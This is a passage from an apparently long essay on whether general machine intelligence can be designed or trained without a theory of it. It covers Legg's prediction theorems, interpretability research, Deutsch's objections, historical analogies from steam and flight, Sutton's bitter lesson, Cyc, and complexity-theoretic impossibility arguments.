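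Other evidence points toward special tricks. People are excellent at seeing and finding their way, as their ancestors needed to be, but struggle with long mental arithmetic. Salamon and colleagues think that people manage unfamiliar tasks by adapting older abilities, for example by using their visual abilities to picture abstract ideas. The evidence from human culture is also mixed. The scientific method made whole societies more capable, but so did potato farming and Arabic numerals. Salamon and colleagues found AI research up to 2010 similarly mixed, and concluded only that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility.

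Large language models have since provided a much stronger version of the brain-size evidence, because the same basic training method produces more capable models when developers give it more data and computation. But a short training program can fill a trillion parameters with special-case tricks learned from text. McCarthy could therefore be right about the learning procedure, and Cosmides and Tooby about what the resulting model contains. In that case, people might understand how to make a mind well before they understand how that mind works.

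### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that, for one strict meaning of "general", no method that a computer can run is both nearly as general and nearly as simple.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. He allowed them unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a program as learning a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes, even if nobody could say when.

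The proof begins by constructing, for any predictor, an infinite sequence of digits that the predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of the one the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier digits.

The sequence that defeats a predictor is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines to reverse each guess. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

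Now suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n. The sequence that defeats it must have a complexity greater than n, since otherwise the predictor would have learned it. But that sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, so the predictor must also have a complexity of about n or more:

K(predictor) > n − c

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that does not depend on n. Legg also showed that some predictors with complexity only slightly above n can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. A program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million digits must itself be at least about a million digits long.

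His second result is that beyond a certain complexity nobody can prove that such a predictor works. A program could go through all possible proofs, one after another, until it found a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then print that predictor and stop. This program would be short, because it would contain only the rules of mathematics, a procedure for listing proofs, and the number n, which takes about 20 binary digits to write when n is a million. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor it printed. But the first result rules out any description of the predictor much shorter than n, so for large n the search can never succeed, even though such predictors exist. Legg estimated that this limit takes effect when n is around 1,000.

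Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is about the strongest mathematical support for the view that nobody will design a machine intelligence from theory, but it depends on a standard that general intelligence does not have to meet. Legg's predictors must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences constructed to do the opposite of whatever they predict. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, it could construct such a sequence for a person too, yet people are generally intelligent. There is no reason to expect real events to contradict someone's predictions every time.

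Legg traced the difficulty to sequences that take an extremely long time to compute. He showed that a single short predictor can learn any sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, once n is large enough. That would cover practically anything a real process could produce. But this predictor is far too slow to use. After a hundred digits, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 10⁶⁰ steps in all. The important question for machine intelligence is whether a fairly simple predictor can run quickly and do well on the sequences that actually occur. Legg suggested limiting both the predictors and the sequences, but warned that this would make the analysis much more difficult.

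Complexity also need not prevent understanding. A thousand binary digits is 125 bytes, about two lines of ordinary text, and programmers understand programs thousands of times longer. Legg's results rule out an elegant theory of all prediction and, beyond some level of complexity, rule out proof, but engineers understand many things that are neither elegant nor proved.

### Whether the mystery is in the mind or in the observer

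Another reply to the stronger claim is that it confuses ignorance with knowledge. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about the person, not the phenomenon, so it cannot be what makes the networks work. In his view, people who do not understand intelligence come to see it as inherently chaotic. They believe they have discovered that the problem is intractable, when they know only that they haven't solved it.

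He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised what various acids do and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was difficult to make. Most alchemists probably never thought they were missing a science of chemistry. Once scientists had that insight, the work became much easier, and they could tell which goals were possible.

Yudkowsky listed five popular plans for building AI without understanding it: run neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, wait for intelligence to emerge from the Internet, load a machine with common-sense facts, copy a brain from detailed scans, or evolve a mind by simulated natural selection. He conceded that copying a brain and evolving a mind would both work eventually, though evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. So even he did not think understanding was strictly necessary. He did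 not concede this about running neural networks on a very fast computer, the plan closest to what AI companies later did.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people can also overrate insight. "Some systems can just be a mass of details", he wrote, and the only way to master such a system is to master the details. He argued that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often they come and how many more AI would need, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether a group of a particular size will find them in a reasonable time.

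That reply is correct, but it leaves much of the second premise unrefuted. Yudkowsky's argument counts against the claim that people can never understand intelligence, because past failure is poor evidence of impossibility. The premise is only that they will not understand it soon. Decades of failure by able researchers are evidence for that, so Hanson was right to ask about the record.

The record is still a poor basis for predicting a date. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that general intelligence depends on insights that nobody can schedule. He illustrates this with a checkerboard that has lost two opposite corners, both red, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone could try arrangements for years without getting closer to an answer, then realize that every domino covers one black square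 and one red square. Since the board has 32 black squares and only 30 red ones, the task is impossible. Before that realization nothing measures progress, and a solver one minute away from it looks much like one who will never have it.

Roitblat also says that current models could not solve insight problems whose answers nobody has yet found, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A machine might therefore provide the insights that people lack about intelligence, although people would still have to understand its explanation.

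Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement returns to the subject in 2025, after companies had grown capable systems without a theory of intelligence. It argues that people can understand intelligence, partly because intelligence shows regularities. Fire must once have seemed beyond explanation, but it burned in similar ways in many places, which hinted at a general explanation. Similarly, roughly the same genes that let human brains make handaxes also let them invent nuclear reactors. If intelligence were only a collection of separate tricks, people would have needed a new brain area before they could build reactors.

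*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* also points to the failure of earlier claims that something was beyond science. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" in living things, beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. This is a useful warning, but lists of solved mysteries leave out the unsolved ones. The supplement's main argument, which is stronger, rests on what researchers have already learned. Mathematicians can say exactly what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and how strongly evidence supports it. Programmers also understand all the relevant principles in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because people wrote it by hand. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody has yet built a generally capable system that people understand as well.

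The same text acknowledges that large language models may have no short, complete description. The machinery behind one kind of behaviour might be scattered across a thousand places in a model. But chemists understand fire very well, even though no two logs burn alike and nobody can predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away. If intelligence is similar, people could learn its principles and still be unable to explain everything a particular model does.

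### Reading a trained network

Researchers can look for those principles more easily in neural networks than in brains, because they can record every number in a network and change any of them. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Its early results were discouraging. Researchers showed a network many examples and noted what made each unit, or "neuron", respond. In one image-recognition network, they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

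The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains how this could work. If each concept had its own neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. But if each concept corresponds to a combination of activation levels, two neurons can represent five. The first neuron at half strength with the second inactive might mean "dog", while the first at full strength with the second at half might mean "apple". Because each neuron helps represent several concepts, it is hard to interpret on its own.

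Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this account on 15 October 2026 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to the faces of foxes and to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata argues that a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. A neuron in a language model might respond first to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

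He tested the idea on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of these neurons. With modern AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 and estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, he put the share at about 90%, counting separately the two directions in which a neuron can respond. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

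The rise from 1.7% to 90% overstates the progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and they come from different models as well as different methods. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is better, and a sample of 500 is large enough to estimate the share to within about four percentage points. It is less certain what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata himself calls the study of language models preliminary.

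Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron, so a complete list of labels would not be enough to explain how the network reasons. Researchers would also have to know how its parts work together.

Anthropic has made some progress in understanding intelligence. Its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares its model Claude to the human brain, in which people can describe and deliberately use only a small part of what is going on. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains the method. For each pattern of activity inside the model, the researchers measured its average effect on what the model later wrote, across many contexts. This identified a set of concepts that the model was ready to put into words. If "France"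 is among them, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked this set, Claude still wrote fluently but lost its more demanding kinds of reasoning. This finding about how a mind is organised resembles a theory that neuroscientists had already proposed for the brain. However, most of what the model does is outside the part that researchers can read with this method.

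Some experts doubt that the rest will ever become clear. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said in October 2024 that he did not think people would ever interpret what happens inside them, for fundamental reasons. He hoped instead that developers could make a model reach its answers through steps that people can follow. The Anthropic researcher Chris Olah has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Some interpretability tools have also disappointed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, notes that one popular method for separating mixed concepts did worse than simple baselines on a standard test. All this concerns particular networks, though, and even a network nobody can fully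 interpret might follow general principles that people can discover.

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, warned that time to understand AI was running out. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their argument that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that people understand AI less and less while AI gets better at modelling people, including their fears and their need to belong. Cammarata's work gives some reason to doubt that understanding is shrinking in absolute terms. In three years, with help from AI tools, he went from interpreting hardly any of the neurons in GPT-2 XL to interpreting most of those in his sample. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and companies are still producing more capable models much faster than anyone can explain the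 old ones.

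## Whether something can be built without being understood

Deutsch thinks people cannot build intelligence without understanding it. In 2012 he compared trying to create an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can explain one to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough" (quoted in a blog post titled *Aeon Magazine*, 2014). His claim is stronger than the argument's first premise, which is only about design. If he is right, the undesigned route fails too, and nobody can build machine intelligence until there is a theory of it.

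### The explanation before the program

In an abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argues that a thinking machine must be possible because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate, in any detail, whatever the laws of physics require objects to do, and brains are physical objects. In his view, only people can create new explanations, such as that apples fall because space-time is curved, and a thinking machine would have to do the same. He rejects self-awareness as the requirement because programmers could easily write a program that passes the mirror test used on apes.

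People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as Karl Popper described, not by extracting them from experience. One of Deutsch's examples is the calendar. By the end of 1999 he had seen the year begin with "19" thousands of times without exception, yet he was not surprised when it began with "20". He knew how calendars work, so he did not expect the pattern to continue. Nobody knows how to write a program that produces explanations, so nobody can say in detail what an AGI program would have to do. Deutsch concluded that people in 2012 were no better at programming one than Turing would have been. He was still hopeful. People can create explanations and apes cannot, so he reasoned that the ability must come from the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that a single idea might be all that was missing.

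In a forum discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, readers objected to both examples. A learner that had seen only dates from the 1900s would get the year 2000 wrong, but one that had also seen arithmetic, as people have, would get it right. The DNA argument has a similar flaw. If intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three, the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans will be small, but a machine that starts with none still needs all four.

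Even if Deutsch is right that thinking consists of conjecture and criticism, it does not follow that whoever makes a thinker must understand this. His own account of human origins is a counterexample. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argued that early humans used their creativity mainly to copy their elders, since they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. On this account, natural selection favoured brains that preserved culture, and it produced the ability to innovate without understanding it or selecting for it. Deutsch considered repeating the process with ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objected that this would cause vast suffering and might end in another static culture, but he did not say that it could not work.

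Deutsch has a separate argument against training. A chess program has a fixed goal, and programmers improve it by limiting the moves it considers to those that lead to that goal. An AGI could play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or refuse to play. It has no fixed criterion of success, so Deutsch expects that programmers will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. This assumes that a trained system can never pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Natural selection favored leaving descendants, yet it produced humans, some of whom choose celibacy.

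The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered Deutsch in 2012 with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that thinking machines are possible but did not accept that missing philosophy was holding them up. He blamed slow computers, too little funding, and the difficulty of getting many components to work together. He argued that general intelligence depends on structures that emerge across a whole system, and that nobody had yet combined the parts in the right way. Developments since then support Goertzel more than Deutsch, because computing power and funding grew enormously and machines became far more capable. But the improvement came largely from scaling up one kind of trained network, and much less from integrating different algorithms as Goertzel had in mind.

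### What would count as proof

SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes an event on 24 September 2025 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch. A future model, GPT-8, would have to solve quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, and explain how it had done so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch said that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The model's reason for picking the problem is essential for him because he thinks that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations.

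Deutsch conceded a good deal in his answer to Altman. GPT-8 would presumably come from training, with no theory of creativity behind it, so if it passed, people would have built a general intelligence without understanding how one works. He has also taken a harder line, in an interview reported in Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person, not a program*. There he said that the sign of AGI would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not anything in the machine. On that view, his claim would be true more or less by definition, because nothing a machine did could count against it, whereas his answer to Altman can at least be tested.

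No machine has passed Altman's test yet. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had worked on for months with the model GPT-6 Astra. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, judged that the work does not come close to establishing such a theory, because it sidesteps or assumes away the problems that stalled the same approach in the 1980s. It would have fallen short of the test even if the physics had succeeded, because Chandrasekaran says the scientist chooses the question and judges whether the answers matter (Exame, *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica*, 2026).

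Mathematics is harder to reconcile with Deutsch's argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. The proof runs to some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, and Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of successful independent checks within a week. Claude's builders had no theory of creativity, yet Claude did most of the work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

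Deutsch could still say that a proof is not an explanation. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, and CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* notes that no human yet knows why the theorem is true. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so proving theorems has the kind of fixed criterion that Deutsch says general intelligence lacks. The problem also came from a human, Riemann. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) made a similar distinction, predicting that deep learning would never achieve the kind of extrapolation that scientific theories make possible.

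This defence is consistent, but it leaves Deutsch with only a claim about choosing problems and finding explanations that people can use. A search for a proof of that length almost certainly involved proposing intermediate results that nobody had supplied and discarding the ones that failed, which looks a lot like conjecture and criticism. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch denied that new ideas are just recombinations of old ones, since our ancestors banged rocks together and could not build skyscrapers. But the earlier literature no more contained this proof than the rocks contained a skyscraper.

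People who define general intelligence by breadth do not need to wait for a theory of quantum gravity, but they also disagree about the evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% with special software that OpenAI had wrapped around it, and 62.7% without it, on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

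### Engines and aeroplanes before their theories

Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a response to Deutsch's essay, suggested that in this field practice might come before theory. Other technologies have developed in that order. The steam engine, the usual example, came more than a century before thermodynamics, the science of heat and work.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, had a steam engine working near Dudley in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. A beam connected the piston to a pump that drained a coal mine. The jet may have been discovered by accident. Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who worked on early Newcomen engines, wrote that cold water once leaked into the cylinder of a trial model through a badly soldered flaw, and the piston came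 down so hard that it broke the apparatus.

When Newcomen built his steam engine, nobody knew what heat is. But natural philosophers had known for more than half a century that air has weight and that steam condenses to a tiny fraction of its volume. In 1690 Denis Papin used these facts to raise and lower a piston in a small tube. Historians disagree about how much of this work had reached Newcomen, but his engine would make little sense to anyone who did not understand that the atmosphere exerts pressure.

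Later improvements needed more understanding, though still no general theory. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the work a Newcomen engine got from its coal by building a small test engine and changing one thing at a time. James Watt went further by finding out why the engine wasted steam. He measured how much steam a model engine used and worked out that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after cold water had cooled it. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot.

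Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and even he treated heat as an indestructible fluid, which is wrong. In the form that physicists had given it by the 1850s, the theory sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the maximum efficiency for steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Newcomen's engines were less than 1% efficient. Engineers could now see how much room they had for improvement and why hotter steam was worth the trouble, but by then steam engines had been draining mines for over a hundred years.

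Aeroplanes are a closer match for Deutsch's flying skyscrapers. Wilbur and Orville Wright had a formula for lift:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × a number for the wing's shape

The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wings, and found that the usual value of the air-pressure coefficient in their lift equation, 0.005, was too high. They put this coefficient, associated with John Smeaton, at about 0.0033, which meant the old value alone overstated lift by about half. They flew in December 1903, before there was a theory that let engineers calculate the lift of real wings. Ludwig Prandtl's group at Göttingen developed one during the First World War.

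The Wrights therefore knew which quantities mattered and could measure whether a change had helped, even though they could not explain why air holds up a wing. They learned something from each glider that helped them with the next. Adding floors to a skyscraper brings it no closer to flight. Deutsch's comparison is fair if AI development is more like adding floors than improving gliders. AI developers have many measurements that improve as they add data and computation, but Deutsch denies that any of these measure progress toward thinking.

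Steam and flight are also examples drawn only from successes. The alchemists, to whom Yudkowsky compared AI researchers, put practice before theory too, and they never turned lead into gold. Steam and flight show that people can sometimes build things they only partly understand, but they cannot show that a mind is one of those things.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do something well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. He liked to quote a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that, according to the theory of evolution, "Absolute Ignorance" could make a perfect machine. The critic meant this to show that the theory was absurd, but Dennett replied that it was exactly what Darwin had discovered. Termites, for example, build towers that look something like the Sagrada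 Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, without the drawings and reasons Gaudí had, or any idea of the tower.

Dennett saw the same inversion in Turing's work. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a clerk who did sums, and employers wanted clerks who understood arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do the clerk's work by following steps so simple that they require no understanding.

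Both examples count against the idea that intelligence has to come from a greater intelligence. Only natural selection, though, is a direct counterexample to the claim that making a mind requires understanding one, because it made minds without understanding anything. Turing's machine also understands nothing, but it is the product rather than the maker, and its maker understood it perfectly. Deutsch also accepts that evolution made people, so he and Dennett do not really disagree about that.

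Dennett and Deutsch disagree about what comprehension is. Dennett thought that it comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together, so a machine that keeps gaining competences could come to understand by small steps. Deutsch draws a sharp line between creating explanations and everything else, including what apes do. Today's systems may already be part of the way to comprehension if Dennett is right, but if Deutsch is right, they could improve indefinitely without getting any nearer.

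### The bitter lesson

The history of AI research is also evidence about how much a maker needs to know. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, summed up 70 years of that research in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his view, researchers with a fixed amount of computation do best by building in what people know about the problem, which they also find satisfying. But over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge becomes an obstacle.

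Many chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but Deep Blue won in 1997 by massive search, examining up to 200 million positions a second. Go researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, until large-scale search and learning from self-play succeeded about twenty years after chess. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that people should build in only methods that let a machine discover them.

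The cases show that the makers needed little knowledge of chess or speech, but not that they could do without understanding their own methods. Deep Blue's programmers knew exactly how its search worked, and they had also written thousands of features of chess positions into it with help from grandmasters.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the celebrated successes still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. Image-recognition networks, for example, owed much to the convolutional network, a design that applies the same small filters to every part of a picture. A person had built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. People had also labelled the huge sets of pictures used to train these networks. Brooks wanted any comparison to count everything a solution required, including the human work,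 and he doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper as it had before.

His point about labels has since weakened. Language models learn mostly from text that nobody labelled, and a single network design, the transformer, now handles text, images and sound. His main point still stands, because people invented the transformer and choose what it learns from. But for this they mostly need to know about learning, and very little about how anyone reasons.

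### Forty years of Cyc

Hand-design has also had a long trial. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project in Austin, Texas, to write down common sense. Lenat thought the programs of the time were brittle because they lacked the millions of facts that nobody bothers to state, such as that a dead person stays dead. His team wrote such facts in formal logic so that a reasoning program could combine them, and called the system Cyc. In one of Lenat's examples, a user asks for pictures of happy people and Cyc finds one with the caption "a man watching his daughter learn to walk". The caption does not mention happiness, but Cyc could infer it from statements about parents, love and children's achievements.

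In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. He expected that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest on its own, and he hoped to reach that point in the 1990s. By the time he died in 2023, the project had used well over a thousand person-years and the system held tens of millions of statements. Cyc had paying customers, but people were still writing much of its knowledge by hand, and it was still far from general intelligence.

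Cyc was a single project with a small budget by today's standards, so its failure cannot settle whether hand-design is possible. Formal logic may also have been the wrong material. Deutsch would not count Cyc against his view, since he has written that giving programs more predetermined functions will never add up to generality. Lenat had a theory of which facts programs lacked, but no theory of how thinking works. Both Deutsch and Sutton would have predicted that he would fail, so his failure doesn't favor either view. The success of trained language models at common sense is better evidence, because Sutton's rule led people to expect it and Deutsch's did not.

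### Whether anyone can model a mind

Some critics hold that neither route will work. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that mathematics cannot supply the model a computer would need to match human intelligence, which is a model of the system that produces human behaviour. They describe the mind as a complex system whose parts interact in ways that depend on which parts they are and on the context. Energy constantly flows through it, and it keeps changing into something new. Such a system does not settle into a stable pattern of behaviour, so no sample of its past is representative of its future.

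This rules out training as firmly as it rules out design by hand. A trained network is a mathematical model fitted to samples, and Landgrebe and Smith say the samples will make the model wrong. They use conversation as their main example, because each remark can change what the rest of the conversation is about, and they conclude that machines will not master it.

To be as capable as a person, a machine does not need to predict in detail what a particular person will say next week, which may well never be possible. Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather for a given day next year, yet their models generate realistic weather. Similarly, to converse well, a system only needs to produce one of the many replies that would make sense.

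More recent evidence also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's example. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was which. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly object that five minutes is short and that passing for human is different from having a will of one's own. But GPT-4.5 is a network fitted to samples of human language, and it did far better than one would expect from their argument.

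### A proof that learning is intractable

The other argument comes with a theorem. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, said in 2024 that they had proved it computationally intractable to create human-like intelligence by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one. She can use whatever learning method she likes, and she can draw as many examples as she wants of situations and of what people do in them. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

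Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation whose description takes n digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin can be tiny and may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learning method may also fail often.

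The proof shows that such a method would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. Anyone with Dr Ingenia's method could run it on the examples and then test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the first case would hold. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has ever found one. Here, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If no such methods exist, Dr Ingenia cannot have hers either. In a talk abstract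 for the Society for Mathematical Psychology, van Rooij concluded that any AI systems people create in the short run are "at best decoys".

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 does not undermine the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, even ones that make random choices. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the best-known NP-hard problem, takes exponential time, so that the work multiplies by some fixed factor with every variable added. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on 26 October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. Anthropic separately published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, a method whose running time grows more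 slowly than any fixed exponential. A method can beat exponential time and still be slow. With 10,000 variables, one that took 2 to the power of √n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to be practical. The refutation would have removed the support for a version of the theorem that said learning takes exponential time. Whether NP-hard problems have fast methods is the P versus NP question, or close to it, and remains open.

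The theorem's main weakness is what it assumes about the data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, noticed that the symbol for the source of the examples stands for human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it stands for any source that a computer can sample quickly, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

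Guerzhoy supports this with a reduction to absurdity. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though machines have done this well since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling one puzzle hard because it belongs to a family that contains hard puzzles.

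Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out, as Guerzhoy allows, that people can carry out algorithms, so some human behaviour might be as unlearnable as a good cipher. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but a machine that failed at this would be no less intelligent. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible, only that nobody has shown it to be infeasible. Language models provide some evidence that it is feasible. Predicting the next word a person wrote is a case of learning what people do in a situation, and the models do this far better than chance. This evidence cannot refute a theorem about what happens as the length n of a situation grows without limit, but the situations people face are limited in length.

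The theorem comes with a qualification. As Neerlandistiek (2024) puts it in announcing a lecture by van Rooij, learning is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning system makes such assumptions, as the convolutional network does about pictures. Someone with a theory of thinking could derive the right assumptions from it, but it is also possible to try out different designs without a theory and keep those that learn well, as the Wrights did with their wings.

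## What evolution shows about blind search

Evolution also proceeded without a theory, by generating variants and keeping those that worked. It is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without help from an existing intelligence. Nobody designed people, so the argument's third premise, that processes involving no understanding can produce intelligence, is true as stated. But one success does not show how often such a process succeeds. If evolution was extraordinarily lucky, or if imitating it would take more resources than anyone could provide, human origins are a poor guide to how machine intelligence will arrive.

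The roboticist Hans Moravec had cited evolution as grounds for confidence about AI since the 1970s. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a passage in which he compares the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things can fly before people managed it, and Moravec thought that the several kinds of animal intelligence should make people just as confident of matching them soon. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave the argument two premises:

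1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Few researchers dispute the first premise. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two reasons for accepting the second. One is that the problem cannot be very hard if a blind process solved it, so engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method they choose. The other is that people could run simulated evolution on fast computers until it produced intelligence again.

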